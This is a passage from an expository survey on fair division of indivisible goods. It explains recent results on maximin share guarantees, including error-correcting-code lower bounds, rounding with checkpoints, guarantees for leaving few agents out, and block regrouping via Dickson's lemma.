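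Ezra and Garbuz found an additive construction in September 2026. It uses an error-correcting code, which is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, called codewords, any two of which differ in many places. Each agent gets her own codeword, and the many differences between codewords ensure that any two agents disagree.

The codewords have length k = 8⌈log n⌉, where log is base 2 and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Half of the digits in each codeword are 1s, and any two codewords differ in at least k/4 places. We can find at least 2^(k/8) such codewords, which is at least n, by repeatedly picking one from the remaining strings and striking out every string that differs from it in fewer than k/4 places. For 65,536 agents, k is 128, and any two codewords differ in at least 32 places.

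Each place in a codeword determines one of two labels, an even number for a 0 and an odd number for a 1. For example, the codeword 0110 gives the labels 0, 3, 5 and 6, one from each of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}. So each agent has k of the 2k labels, and if two codewords differ in d places, each of their agents has d labels that the other lacks. Every agent's labels add up to the same number, because every codeword has the same number of 1s.

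All agents agree on a weight for every good. An agent's value for a good is three times its weight plus a small correction that may depend on her labels:

| Goods | Number | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | n − 2k − 2 | T | 0 |
| Z | 2k | T − H | +1 |
| G | k | H | −1 |
| X, one for each label j | 2k | x_j | −1 if j is not her label, otherwise 0 |
| Y, one for each label j | 2k | H − x_j | +1 if j is her label, otherwise 0 |
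| P | 1 | T − U | 0 |
| Q | 1 | T − kH + U | −k |

Here T = 68k³, H = 17k², x_j = k(6k + j), and U is the total weight of the X goods that carry an agent's labels, which is the same for every agent. The X and Y goods for one label together weigh H, the same as one G. As in the nine-good instance, any two agents' values for a good differ by at most 1.

An agent can divide the goods into n bundles of weight T whose corrections cancel:

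- each D alone;
- each Z either with a G or with the X and Y goods of a label she doesn't have;
- P with the X goods of all her labels;
- Q with the Y goods of all her labels.

Every bundle is then worth exactly 3T = 204k³ to her, which is also her proportional share. So her MMS is 204k³.

### Why the recipients of P and Q conflict

Ezra and Garbuz prove that every allocation leaves some agent more than k/24 short of her MMS. Suppose instead that everyone is at most k/24 short. The n goods of types D, Z, P and Q are heavy, and all the others together are worth less than one acceptable bundle, so each agent must get exactly one heavy good. All weights are multiples of k, so a bundle lighter than T is at least 3k below a full share before corrections, and corrections can make up at most k + 1. Every bundle must therefore weigh exactly T.

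Each D must therefore be alone in its bundle, and each Z needs light goods of total weight exactly H. A single G has this weight. Otherwise the weight has to come from X goods, which weigh between 6k² and 8k², and Y goods, which weigh between 9k² and 11k². Two X goods weigh less than 17k², and three X goods or two Y goods weigh more. One X and one Y weigh exactly 17k² only if they have the same label. So if an X is not in a bundle with a Z, neither is its matching Y, and both must go with P or Q.

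Say that Ann gets Q and Ben gets P. The rest of the argument compares their labels:

1. Q has a correction of −k, and only the Y goods of Ann's own labels can offset it, by 1 each. She has k labels, so if d of these Y goods are missing from her bundle, she is at least d short. So d is at most k/24.
2. The Y goods of all Ann's labels would fill the weight beside Q exactly. With only d missing, at most 2d other goods fit there.
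3. The matching X goods must therefore go almost entirely to Ben. At most d of Ann's labels have their X good in a bundle with a Z, and at most 2d have it beside Q. For all her other labels, the X good is in Ben's bundle.
4. Each X good whose label Ben doesn't have costs him 1. Only Y goods of his own labels could make up for this, and at most d Y goods are left for him. So he has at most d + k/24 X goods whose labels aren't his.

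Ann therefore has at most 3d + d + k/24 ≤ 5k/24 labels that Ben lacks. But their codewords differ in at least k/4 = 6k/24 places, so she has at least 6k/24 such labels, a contradiction. Any two agents could be the ones who get P and Q, so every pair of agents must have codewords that are far apart.

The loss is thus more than

$$
\frac{k/24}{204k^3}=\frac{1}{4896\,k^2}.
$$

For 65,536 agents, a full share is 427,819,008 and the proved shortfall is more than 5⅓, so the loss is more than one part in 80 million. The size of the proved loss depends on the distance between codewords. If two agents' labels could differ in only a few places, the same corrections would create a shortfall of only a few units, and the loss would be of order 1/k³ instead of 1/k².

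Since k is about 8 log n, the loss falls in proportion to 1/(log n)². Doubling the number of agents adds only 8 places to each codeword. The formula of Feige and colleagues falls much faster:

| Agents | Codeword length k | 1/n⁴ | 1/(4896k²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 128 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| about 1 million (2²⁰) | 160 | 8.3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| about 4 billion (2³²) | 256 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

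At 65,536 agents, the new bound is about 230 billion times as large as 1/n⁴. The exact form of the older bound is about sixteen times 1/n⁴ for large groups, which barely changes the comparison. Both losses are far too small to matter to anyone dividing real goods. Their importance is theoretical. For example, a guarantee of 1 − 1/n can't hold for all large n. There is also a very wide gap between the new upper bound and the best explicit numerical guarantee for 65,536 agents, which is 7/9.

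The construction needs only 5k more goods than agents, which is 640 extra goods for 65,536 agents. Feige proved that the number of extra goods must grow at least in proportion to log n in any bad instance, so the construction uses about as few as possible.

### Bad instances with agents to spare

If the loss stayed above some fixed number, such as 1/1,000, for arbitrarily large n, then α_n would not tend to 1. Nobody found instances with such a loss, and in early November 2026 *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* (Feige and Grinberg, 2026) explained why the known constructions could not produce them. All of these constructions still work when there are surplus agents, meaning that whoever divides the goods may choose n agents from a larger pool and give the others nothing. Each chosen agent only has to get their share for n bundles.

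In the grid with n rows, we can choose n − 2 row agents and n − 2 column agents, 2n − 4 in all. Any n of them include at least two of each type, so any n of them are in conflict. The code construction allows a much larger pool. If we remove all the D goods from the instance with k = 128, 898 goods remain for 258 agents. Whichever 258 agents we choose from a pool of 65,536, at least one falls short by the same amount as before.

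Feige and Grinberg proved that for any ε > 0 and any fraction ρ below 1, if n is large enough, every pool of at least (1 + ε)n agents contains n who can all get a ρ fraction of their MMS. So if a family of instances stays bad even when the n agents can be chosen from a pool 1% larger than n, its loss must tend to zero as n grows. A constant loss could come only from instances that are bad for one particular group of n agents but are no longer bad when the agents can be chosen from a slightly larger pool.

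The theorem also covers instances without surplus agents if they have fewer than (2 − ε)n goods. With so few goods, at least εn bundles of an MMS partition contain a single good. In an ordered instance, each of the εn most valuable goods is therefore worth a full share to every agent. Any εn agents can take them, so whoever divides the goods can choose which agents remain to share the rest. This choice, which also made the diamond harmless, provides the surplus.

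Feige and Grinberg wrote at the time that they had no strong belief about whether α_n tends to 1 without surplus agents. Three weeks later, they and Lin and colleagues proved independently that it does. Lin and colleagues also bounded how slowly this happens. For some constants c and C and all large n, the loss satisfies

$$
\frac{c}{(\log n)^2}\;\le\;1-\alpha_n\;\le\;C\left(\frac{\log\log n}{\log n}\right)^{1/8},
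$$

where the left side comes from the code construction. The two sides behave very differently. Multiplying log n by 1.42 is enough to halve the left side. To halve the right side, log n has to grow at least 256-fold, which means raising the number of agents to the 256th power.

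## How many agents can receive their full share at once?

The guarantees so far give every agent the same fraction of their maximin share. Another option is to give some agents their full shares and leave the others out. Feige and Grinberg proved in November 2026 that all but O((log n)²) of n agents can get their full maximin shares at the same time (O(·) hides a constant factor), so only a small fraction of a large group has to miss out.

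### Shares computed with extra bundles

Researchers usually state such results in terms of a weaker share. An agent's 1-out-of-d maximin share is the most she can guarantee herself by dividing the goods into d bundles and taking the one she values least, where d is larger than the number of agents n. The agent who valued six goods at 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 has an MMS of 8 when there are three agents, but her 1-out-of-4 share is 5 and her 1-out-of-5 share is 4. The share never rises as d increases, because merging two of d + 1 bundles gives a division into d bundles whose worst bundle is at least as good.

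Budish proposed d = n + 1 as the benchmark for his course-allocation method. In *Guaranteeing Maximin Shares*, Hosseini and Searns point out that his method doesn't settle the question for indivisible goods, because it may hand out more seats than exist or leave some unused.

Guaranteeing n agents their 1-out-of-d shares is equivalent to guaranteeing full maximin shares (MMS) to any n agents chosen from a group of d. In a group of d, an agent's full MMS is her 1-out-of-d share, because both are defined by dividing the goods into d bundles. So if n agents can always get their 1-out-of-d shares, any n agents chosen from the group can get their full MMS when the others are ignored. Conversely, if any n of d agents can always get their full MMS, we can add d − n dummy agents to a group of n and give the original agents their full MMS in the larger group, which is their 1-out-of-d shares.

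The two statements can still sound very different. *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) gives the example of n agents who each value n goods at 1. Each agent's MMS is 1, and everyone can have it. But each agent's 1-out-of-(n + 1) share is 0, because one of the n + 1 bundles must be empty. So for a fixed group of n agents, a guarantee with d = n + 1 doesn't ensure any positive fraction of the ordinary MMS. For n + 1 agents, the same guarantee means that all but one of them can receive their full share.

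### How few extra bundles are enough

Elad Aigner-Horev and Erel Segal-Halevi showed that d = 2n − 2 is always enough. Hosseini and Searns then proved that any two thirds of the agents can get their full MMS, which gives d = ⌈3n/2⌉, and *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* improved this to ⌊3n/2⌋. In 2024 Hannaneh Akrami, Jugal Garg and colleagues reached d = 4⌈n/3⌉. In all these bounds, the number of bundles beyond n grows in proportion to n. Ezra and Garbuz gave the first bound in which it grows more slowly, d = n + O(√(n log n)), and Feige and Grinberg lowered this to n + 46(1 + log n)².

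For 1,048,576 agents (2²⁰), the bounds compare as follows:

| Sufficient d | Extra bundles | Part of the d agents left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2n − 2 | 1,048,574 | 50% |
| 3n/2 | 524,288 | 33% |
| 4⌈n/3⌉ | 349,528 | 25% |
| n + O(√(n log n)) | about 103,000 | 9% |
| n + 46(1 + log n)² | 20,286 | 2% |

The constant 46 makes the last bound useless for small groups. It beats 4⌈n/3⌉ only from about 36,000 agents on.

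For four agents, the smallest d for which a 1-out-of-d MMS allocation always exists is 5. *1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents* (Schwerdtfeger, 2026) proves that d = 5 is enough, and the proof was checked in Lean. No smaller d works, since four agents can't always all get their full MMS (d = 4). The proof uses the lone divider procedure with an added rule that every bundle must contain exactly one of the four most valuable goods. Without this rule, the procedure can fail at d = 5.

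We can scale Ben's values so that he can divide the goods into five bundles worth 1 each. If k bundles that he values below 1 have been taken, the remaining goods are worth more than 5 − k to him, and he needs only 4 − k bundles. This leaves more than one share to cover the waste when he fills his bundles one at a time. The rule also ensures that one of the top four goods is left for each of these bundles.

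The first cut is harder because Ben has exactly one share to spare. If the fourth-best good is worth at most 1/3 to him, he wastes at most 1/3 on each of the first three bundles he fills, so enough is left for the fourth. Otherwise, no bundle of his five-part division can contain three of the top four goods. In the worst case, two bundles contain two top goods each and the other three contain none. Ben separates both pairs and completes the four resulting bundles by splitting two of the other three. Since he can't split goods, both splits may be slightly off, and he uses the last bundle to correct them. With more agents, there may be many pairs to separate, and one spare bundle may not correct all the errors.

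Whether d = n + 1 is enough for every n is still open. For five agents, the bound ⌊3n/2⌋ gives 7.

### Who goes short

Since the guarantee holds for any choice of n agents, the organizers can decide in advance who may get less than a full share, without knowing anyone's preferences. Hosseini and Searns suggest giving priority to senior students who need a course to graduate. The organizers could also draw lots, which in a group of about a million would give each agent a 98% chance of a full share. Ezra and Garbuz's lottery also gives each agent at least her proportional share on average, and it leaves a given agent below her full MMS with probability O((log n / n)^(1/3)).

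Maximizing the fraction of their MMS that the worst-off agent receives can leave few agents with a full share. For every n ≥ 4, Hosseini and Searns construct instances in which every allocation that maximizes this fraction gives at most three agents (four if n is odd) their full MMS. The goods sit in a grid with many dimensions, and the agents come in pairs. Each pair has its own direction for slicing the grid into bundles worth a full share, and values nearly all the slices in other directions at slightly less. An allocation that gives everyone close to a full share must slice the grid in one direction, so almost everyone outside one pair falls slightly short. If these instances are large enough, nearly all the agents could get their full shares instead, but the few left out might get much less.

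If no agent can be left out, the organizers can add copies of some goods. Feige and Grinberg show that with m goods and n agents, adding one copy of each of O(m(log n)²/n) suitable goods is enough to give everyone their full MMS, calculated from the original goods.

### Turning bundles into requests

To prove their bound, Feige and Grinberg choose one bundle for almost every agent from her own division of the goods, so that the chosen bundles can all be provided at once. Overlapping bundles can sometimes be provided together in an ordered instance, where all agents rank the goods the same way, because each agent is at least as happy with a higher-ranked good in place of one in her bundle. We can therefore treat the j-th good in a bundle as a request for any one of the first j goods. Suppose Ben's chosen bundle consists of the 1st and 6th goods and Carol's consists of the 2nd and 6th. Giving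 Ben goods 1 and 3 and Carol goods 2 and 4 fills all four requests.

Requests can all be filled with different goods exactly when, for every j, at most j of them are limited to the first j goods. This is a case of Hall's theorem, which the lone divider method also uses. The condition is necessary because j goods can fill at most j requests. To see that it is sufficient, sort the requests by their limits, smallest first, and use the k-th good for the k-th request. If that request is limited to the first j goods, then at least k requests are, so k is at most j and the good is acceptable.

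After scaling the values, every agent can divide the goods into d bundles worth exactly 1 each. Suppose each agent takes a fraction 1/d of each of her bundles. Her bundles together contain each good once, so she requests a total of j/d goods from the first j. All n agents together request nj/d, which is less than j because d > n. The condition holds for every j with some slack, but only for fractions of bundles. The rest of the proof replaces these fractions with whole bundles for almost all the agents.

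### Rounding the fractions

Each fraction is a weight that has to become 0 or 1. The weights must satisfy linear conditions. Each agent's weights add up to 1, counting an extra weight for getting no bundle, and the requests for the first j goods must not exceed a limit. The weights that satisfy these conditions form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. At a corner of this solid, the number of weights strictly between 0 and 1 is at most the number of conditions that hold exactly. Moving to a corner therefore makes many weights 0 or 1 if there are few conditions, but a separate condition for every j would be far too many.

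Feige and Grinberg enforce the condition only at certain positions in the ranking, called checkpoints, and work in rounds:

1. They lower every unsettled weight by a small amount p and move what they remove to the option of getting no bundle. This frees room at every position, in proportion to the number of unsettled requests up to that point.
2. They place the checkpoints so that the requests between one checkpoint and the next position that matters add at most a fraction p to the count. Even if all these requests grow to full weight, the room freed in step 1 is enough.
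3. They move to a corner that doesn't increase the requests at any checkpoint and keeps as much weight as possible on real bundles.

Suppose X weights are unsettled at the start of a round. With p = 4(1 + ln(hX))/X, where the requests refer to at most h goods, there are at most X/4 checkpoints. Let Z be the number of weights still unsettled at the corner. Any agent with an unsettled weight has at least two, so at most Z/2 agents are undecided. One further condition deals with small goods. This gives

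$$Z \;\le\; \frac{Z}{2}+\frac{X}{4}+1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z\;\le\;\frac{X}{2}+2.$$

Each round therefore roughly halves the number of unsettled weights. There are fewer than 2n² at the start, so after about 2 log n rounds at most 16 remain. These belong to at most eight agents, whom the procedure drops. Each round loses at most pX = 4(1 + ln(hX)) agents' worth of weight, which is proportional to log n because h is at most nd. Over all the rounds, the procedure drops fewer than 23(1 + log n)² agents.

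The limit on h is needed because a bundle may contain any number of tiny goods. Feige and Grinberg make requests only for the nd most valuable goods. If an agent's chosen bundle is worth less than 1 without its smaller goods, she makes up the difference by taking goods at regular intervals from the rest of the ranking. She starts with the best of these, so her selection is worth at least as much to her as the same fraction of all the small goods. Rounding up adds at most one good per agent, or n in total, which is less than 1/d of the goods up to any position beyond nd.

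### Serving the dropped agents

The extra bundles help the dropped agents, who still need their 1-out-of-d shares. The procedure fills the k-th request with good number ⌈kd/(n + 1)⌉ instead of the k-th good, which spreads the chosen goods along the ranking. For every j, the served agents then take at most a fraction (n + 1)/d of the first j goods. The goods they take are worth at most n + 1 to anyone, so goods worth at least d − n − 1 remain.

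The dropped agents share the remaining goods by bag filling, with a target of 1. No good is worth more than 1, so each bag takes goods worth less than 2 to each agent still waiting. The remaining goods are therefore enough for (d − n)/2 agents, which is why the constant in the bound for d is 46, twice 23. For 65,536 agents, the procedure drops at most 6,647, so 13,294 extra bundles are enough for all of them.

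If d equals n, this calculation leaves nothing for the dropped agents. To give every agent almost a full MMS, Feige and Grinberg, and Lin and colleagues, use the same rounding but also rely on a large group containing many agents with similar values.

Ezra and Garbuz also start from fractions of bundles and round them. Feige and Grinberg attribute much of their improvement to adapting the checkpoints to the weights still unsettled in each round.

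### How many goods always allow full shares

With few enough goods, all agents can get their full MMS. For three agents the limit is eight goods, because the nine-good instance doesn't allow full shares and every smaller instance does. Hummel (2023) proved in *On Lower Bounds for Maximin Share Guarantees* that n + 6 goods always allow full shares unless n is 3. The limit for four agents is therefore ten goods, since the eleven-good instance doesn't allow full shares. Hummel also proved that n + 7 goods always allow them when there are at least eight agents.

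For large groups, the argument starts with an ordered instance that has n + c goods, where c is less than n. As in the earlier case of fewer than 2n goods, each of the n − c best goods is worth a full share to everyone. Every agent can rearrange her division so that each of these goods is a bundle by itself and the other 2c goods form c bundles. Any n − c agents can then take the best goods, leaving the other c agents to share the remaining 2c goods.

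The number of ways to split 2c goods into c bundles doesn't depend on n, so in a large enough group, some c − 1 agents split the contested goods in the same way. They can share these goods with any other agent, who chooses a bundle first. For c = 6 there are 1,323,652 possible splits, and this argument requires 5,294,609 agents. Hummel's bound from the previous section, which uses a finer comparison of bundles, requires only about 60, and his case analysis removed this requirement for every n except 3. But the bound contains the factor c!, so it grows faster than b^c for any fixed b.

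Feige replaced it with a bound that is exponential in c. Sort each agent's c bundles by how many goods they contain, largest first, and call her j-th bundle popular if at least j agents accept it. If all of one agent's bundles are popular, we can give them out in order. When we reach the j-th bundle, only j − 1 agents have received one, so at least one agent who accepts it has not. The other agents then take the n − c best goods, one each, and everyone has a full share.

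So in a bad instance, every agent has at least one unpopular bundle. It can't be her largest, because she accepts that one herself. It must be her j-th largest for some j of at least 2, and so contains at most 2c/j goods. Agents with the same unpopular bundle in j-th place all accept it, so there are fewer than j of them. The 2c contested goods have 4^c subsets, and for larger j the bundles are so small that far fewer are possible. A bad instance therefore has at most a constant times 4^c agents, so c must be at least about half of log n.

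Feige reduced the base from 4 to 2.0922 by counting more carefully, so for large n, full shares are always possible with about n + 0.93 log n goods. This holds for any valuations under which an extra good never makes a bundle worse, though the goods that stand alone need a separate argument. For additive valuations, he raised the number to about n + 1.088 log n.

The limit can't be much higher, because the code construction gives instances with n + 40⌈log n⌉ goods where not every agent can receive a full share. The smallest such instances previously known for large groups had about 3n goods. The largest number of goods that always allows full shares is therefore n + Θ(log n), so the excess over n lies between two constant multiples of log n. With 65,536 agents, Hummel's bound guarantees full shares when there are ten more goods than agents, while the code construction uses 640 more.

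This limit is more useful for small groups. Hummel notes that many cases on the Spliddit website have few agents and, on average, a few times as many goods as agents. The limits of eight goods for three agents and ten for four include some of these cases, but in a large group the guarantee applies only up to little more than one good per person.

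## Why do many agents make full shares possible when every good is large?

The rounding method above leaves out a number of agents proportional to (log n)² and needs extra bundles to serve them. Feige and Grinberg avoid the extra bundles by using the fact that a large enough group contains many agents with much the same values. Their proof is easiest to follow when every good is large and the goods come in a fixed number of types. In that case, everyone in a large enough group can get a full maximin share (MMS).

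### Few types, many copies

Two goods have the same type if each agent values them equally, though different agents may value the type differently. *Fair allocation of a multiset of indivisible items* (Gorantla, Marwaha and Velusamy, 2022) gives the example of a farm that gives surplus produce to its employees. There may be many employees and many vegetables, but only a few kinds of vegetable.

Feige and Grinberg's theorem fixes three whole numbers t, Q and q and makes three assumptions:

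- the goods come in at most t types;
- each agent's value for each good is a whole number from 1 to Q;
- each agent has an MMS partition in which no bundle contains more than q goods.

Then there is a number n(t, Q, q) such that any group of at least that many agents has an allocation that gives everyone her full MMS, regardless of the number of copies of each type.

The second and third assumptions come from the goods being large. If an agent's MMS is 1 and every good is worth at least 1/q to her, a bundle worth exactly 1 can't contain more than q goods. We can also round her values down to numbers on a short fixed list and rescale them to whole numbers, which loses only a small fraction of each bundle's value. The limit on the number of types is a real restriction, and the theorem doesn't allow small goods.

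Gorantla and colleagues had already shown that enough copies of each type of good can make a stricter kind of fairness possible, in which no agent envies another. Their result assumes that at least one agent has a valuation nobody else shares. When all agents are alike, envy can be unavoidable, because two people who value apples equally can't split 1,001 of them without one envying the other. Maximin shares are easier to guarantee when agents are alike, and Feige and Grinberg's proof depends on finding many such agents.

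### The largest class supplies the bundles

Agents with the same valuation form a class. With t types of good and Q possible values for each, there are at most Qᵗ classes, so the largest class, U, has at least n/Qᵗ agents. For example, two types and integer values from 1 to 5 allow 25 valuations, so at least 40 of 1,000 agents have the same valuation.

The proof starts from the MMS partition of an arbitrary agent in U, whom Feige and Grinberg call the supplier. Every agent in U accepts every bundle in this partition. Agents from other classes may reject most of the bundles, but each accepts at least a fixed fraction of them.

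To see why, suppose Ben is not in U, his MMS is μ, and he accepts g of the supplier's n bundles. He values the bundles at μ or more on average, because his own MMS partition divides the same goods into n bundles worth at least μ each. His values are whole numbers, so each bundle he rejects falls at least 1 short of μ. An accepted bundle has at most q goods worth at most Q each, so it exceeds μ by at most qQ − μ. The surpluses have to make up for the shortfalls, so

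$$
n-g \;\le\; g\,(qQ-\mu), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g \;\ge\; \frac{n}{qQ-\mu+1}\;\ge\;\frac{n}{qQ}.
$$

With q = 3 and Q = 5, for instance, Ben accepts at least one bundle in fifteen. That is enough if only a few agents outside U need a bundle, but there may be many such agents, and they may all want the same bundles. Most of them will need bundles made to suit their own values.

### Regrouping two bundles at a time

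Suppose n is even and there are n goods of type A and 3n/2 goods of type B. There are two classes, U and V, with U at least as large as V. Their values for single goods and for some bundles are:

| | A | B | AA | BBB | ABB | AB | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class U | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Class V | 5 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The goods are worth 6n in total to an agent in U. She can divide them into n/2 bundles AA and n/2 bundles BBB, each worth 6, so her MMS is 6. The goods are worth 6.5n in total to an agent in V. Since all values are whole numbers, her MMS is at most 6, and she reaches it with n/2 bundles ABB and n/2 bundles AB.

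We start from the division into AA and BBB. Agents in V reject BBB, but we can regroup one AA and one BBB into one ABB and one AB. This serves two agents in V and leaves the other bundles unchanged. We repeat this until at most one agent in V is left. If one is left, she takes an AA, which is worth 10 to her.

With 20 agents, 13 in U and 7 in V, we start with ten AA bundles and ten BBB bundles. Regrouping three pairs, each an AA and a BBB, serves six agents in V, and the seventh takes an AA. That leaves six AA and seven BBB, one bundle for each agent in U. If V were the larger class, we would start from its division and regroup in the other direction. If U then had an odd number of agents, the one left over would take an ABB, worth 7 to her.

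Feige and Grinberg call such an exchange a block. A block regroups all the goods in some of the supplier's bundles into the same number of bundles for another agent. Its size is the number of bundles it takes, which is two in this example. Because goods of the same type are interchangeable, we can apply a block to any bundles with the right contents, and repeat it as long as enough such bundles remain.

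### Why the blocks stay small

One block always exists, because we can turn all n of the supplier's bundles into Ben's whole MMS partition. But this block is useful only if everyone has Ben's values, and the proof needs blocks that are small compared with n. Feige and Grinberg show that the supplier's partition and Ben's always split into matching blocks of at most D bundles each, where D depends only on t and q.

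A bundle's pattern is the number of goods of each type in it, so AA has the pattern (2, 0) and ABB has (1, 2). With two types and at most three goods per bundle, there are nine possible patterns. We can therefore write a block as a list of 18 whole numbers, nine for the bundles of each pattern that it takes and nine for those that it makes. The list is valid if the block takes at least one bundle, makes as many as it takes, and keeps the number of goods of each type the same. There are infinitely many valid lists, because n can be as large as we like.

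The argument uses Dickson's lemma, which Leonard Eugene Dickson proved in 1913. It applies to any set of lists of K whole numbers, zero included. One list lies below another if it is no larger in any position, and a list is minimal if no other list in the set lies below it. By the lemma, the set has only finitely many minimal lists, and every other list in the set has a minimal one below it.

For example, the pairs of whole numbers whose product is at least 6 have four minimal members: (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1). Every other such pair, like (5, 4), has at least one of these four below it. The lemma fails if fractions are allowed, because the infinitely many pairs (x, 6/x) are then all minimal.

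To prove this, suppose a set had infinitely many minimal lists. Any infinite sequence of whole numbers from zero up has an infinite subsequence that never decreases. So we can keep infinitely many lists whose numbers in the first position never decrease, then keep infinitely many of those whose numbers in the second position never decrease, and so on. After K rounds, no position decreases from one remaining list to the next. The first remaining list then lies below the second, so the second wasn't minimal.

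We apply the lemma to the set of valid blocks. The block that turns the supplier's whole partition into Ben's is in this set, so it is minimal or has a minimal block below it. That minimal block takes no more bundles of any pattern than the supplier has, and it makes only patterns that occur in Ben's partition, all of which he accepts. After we carry it out and set the results aside, the supplier's remaining bundles still match the rest of Ben's partition in number and in goods of each type. Turning these bundles into the rest of his partition is therefore also a valid block, and we can split off another minimal block from it. We repeat this until no bundles are left, which takes at most n steps.

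Every block we split off is minimal, and there are only finitely many minimal blocks for a given t and q. The largest of them determines D, so D does not depend on the number of agents in the group.

The lemma proves that D exists but doesn't say how large it is. With a separate argument about determinants, Feige and Grinberg show that

$$
D=\left(\binom{t+q}{q}-1\right)(t+2)\,q^{t}
$$

is large enough. For two types and bundles of at most three goods, this is 324, although the blocks in the example had only two bundles. Feige and Grinberg came up with blocks themselves. They also used two OpenAI models, which had spent many hours without proving the result until the two researchers supplied ideas like this one.

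### When there are only two classes

The general proof for two classes follows the example. We regroup blocks for V until fewer than D of its agents are left. The supplier's remaining bundles still match the unused part of a V agent's own partition, so she values them at her MMS or more on average. By the same calculation as for Ben, she accepts at least one in every qQ of them. At least n/2 bundles remain, because V has at most half of the agents. So once n is at least 2qQD, there are enough acceptable bundles for every agent remaining in V, and U takes the rest.

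Many agents help because the number of agents left over stays below D, while the number of bundles those agents accept grows in proportion to n.

### Coordinating several classes

With more classes, different agents may want to regroup the same bundles. The example can be extended with a class W, whose agents value A at 5 and B at 2. Their MMS is 7, again from bundles AB and ABB. Suppose there are 100 agents, with 40 in U, 33 in V and 27 in W.

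The supplier's partition has 50 bundles AA and 50 bundles BBB. The 60 agents in V and W reject BBB, which is worth 3 to agents in V and 6 to those in W. Only 50 of them can get AA, and the 40 agents in U can't use all the BBB bundles, so some goods must be regrouped. This wasn't necessary when V was the only other class, because its agents were never more than half the group and could all have taken AA.

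Feige and Grinberg decide how often to use each block with a linear program, which maximizes the number of agents served outside U under two kinds of condition:

- For each pattern, the blocks together may use at most a fraction 1 − |U|/n of the supplier's bundles with that pattern, where |U| is the number of agents in U.
- No class may receive more bundles than it has agents.

If blocks could be used a fractional number of times, there would be a simple perfect solution. Each class has a list of blocks that covers the supplier's partition exactly once, and a class with c agents would use every block on its list c/n times. It would then receive c bundles and use up a fraction c/n of every pattern. These fractions add up to 1 − |U|/n over all classes except U, as the first condition requires. In the example, V regroups 16.5 pairs and W regroups 13.5, which leaves 20 pairs for U.

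To get whole numbers, the proof moves to a corner of the set of solutions, as the earlier rounding method did, so there are at most as many blocks in use as conditions. There is one condition for each pattern and one for each class other than U, and neither number grows with n. We then round every use down. This can't break any condition, and it leaves out at most D agents for each block in use. If there are p patterns and s classes, at most

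$$
D\,(p+s-1)
$$

agents outside U are still without a bundle, however large the group is.

In the example, V regroups 16 pairs and W regroups 13. That serves 32 agents in V and 26 in W, and leaves one agent in each of those classes. There are now 21 bundles AA and 21 bundles BBB. The two remaining agents each take an AA, and the 40 agents in U take the other 19 AA and the 21 BBB.

The first condition also reserves at least a fraction |U|/n of every pattern for the agents who are left over. Without it, the blocks might use up every AA and leave only bundles that those agents reject. Ben accepted at least n/(qQ) bundles at the start, so at least |U|/(qQ) of those remain. Since U has at least n/Qᵗ agents, this number grows with n. Once it reaches D(p + s − 1), the remaining agents outside U can each take an acceptable bundle, one after another. Exactly |U| of the supplier's bundles are then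 left, and every agent in U accepts any of them.

The agents in U are flexible because they will take whatever the others leave. Feige and Grinberg's earlier result got this flexibility from a large class among the agents who had not yet received anything, so it needed surplus agents there.

Lin and colleagues also rely on agents who are alike, but they don't use blocks. They sort agents with similar rounded values into groups and take one representative's MMS partition for each group. They weight each partition's bundles in proportion to the group's size, then round the weights at a corner of a linear program. The chosen bundles may not contain quite the right number of goods from each part of the ranking. To correct this, they drop a few bundles and add a few from the partition of one reference agent, who belongs to the largest class. This is always possible because her partition is itself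 a complete division of the goods into n bundles. The added bundles go to members of her class whom the procedure set aside at the start. Because agents were set aside, each group's weights also add up to slightly more bundles than it has members, so each group still has enough bundles after rounding.

### When there are too few agents

Putting the steps together, the proof works for

$$
n \;\ge\; Q^{t}\cdot qQ\cdot D\cdot\left(p+Q^{t}-1\right).
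$$

For the example with two types, where Q = 5 and q = 3, this requires about four million agents. The number is this large mainly because of the proof, not the goods, since *Maximin share allocations for two types of items* (Chen, Wong and Zhang, 2026) shows that with only two types of good, everyone can get a full share in a group of any size. The paper treats a bundle of x goods A and y goods B as the point (x, y) in a plane. Its procedure gives bundles to one or more agents at a time, chosen so that, for each waiting agent, the average of what remains is still a weighted average of bundles that agent accepts.

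With more types, small groups can fail. In the nine-good instance, where each good is its own type, one agent divides the goods by rows, another by columns and the third in an unbalanced way. No set of one or two rows contains the same goods as a set of one or two columns, so the smallest block that turns rows into columns has three bundles, as many as there are agents. Carrying it out would produce three columns, but there is only one column agent. If we start from the rows, the column agent and the unbalanced agent are both left over, and both accept only the bottom row.

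Suppose there are eight copies of each good and 24 agents, eight with each valuation. Everyone's MMS is still 40, and the block from rows to columns still has three bundles. Two sets of the nine goods, divided by columns, serve six column agents. Two more, divided in the unbalanced way, serve six unbalanced agents. The other four sets stay divided by rows. The remaining two column agents and two unbalanced agents take the four bottom rows, each worth 42 to the agent who takes it, and the eight row agents take the other eight rows.

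The same procedure works for 24 agents however they are spread over the three valuations, because the largest class has at least eight agents and at most two agents from each of the other classes are left over. If we also let leftover agents join other sets, even six agents with two copies of each good can all get full shares. With two agents of each valuation, we divide one set by columns and the other by rows. The column agents take the first two columns, and the row agents take the top two rows. The unbalanced agents take the right-hand column and the bottom row, each worth 42 to them. The general formula, with t = 9, Q = 26 and q = 4, would require about 6 × 10³⁶ agents.

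Bad instances exist for every large n, but they don't contradict the theorem because they don't keep t, Q and q fixed. In the code construction by Ezra and Garbuz, the number of types grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. With 65,536 agents there are 517 types, some bundles in the agents' MMS partitions contain 129 goods, and some single goods are worth a full share, which is over 400 million. Adding agents to that construction also adds types and raises the values, so the group never becomes large enough for the theorem to apply.

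## Does the guarantee fall with the number of agents when values are not additive?

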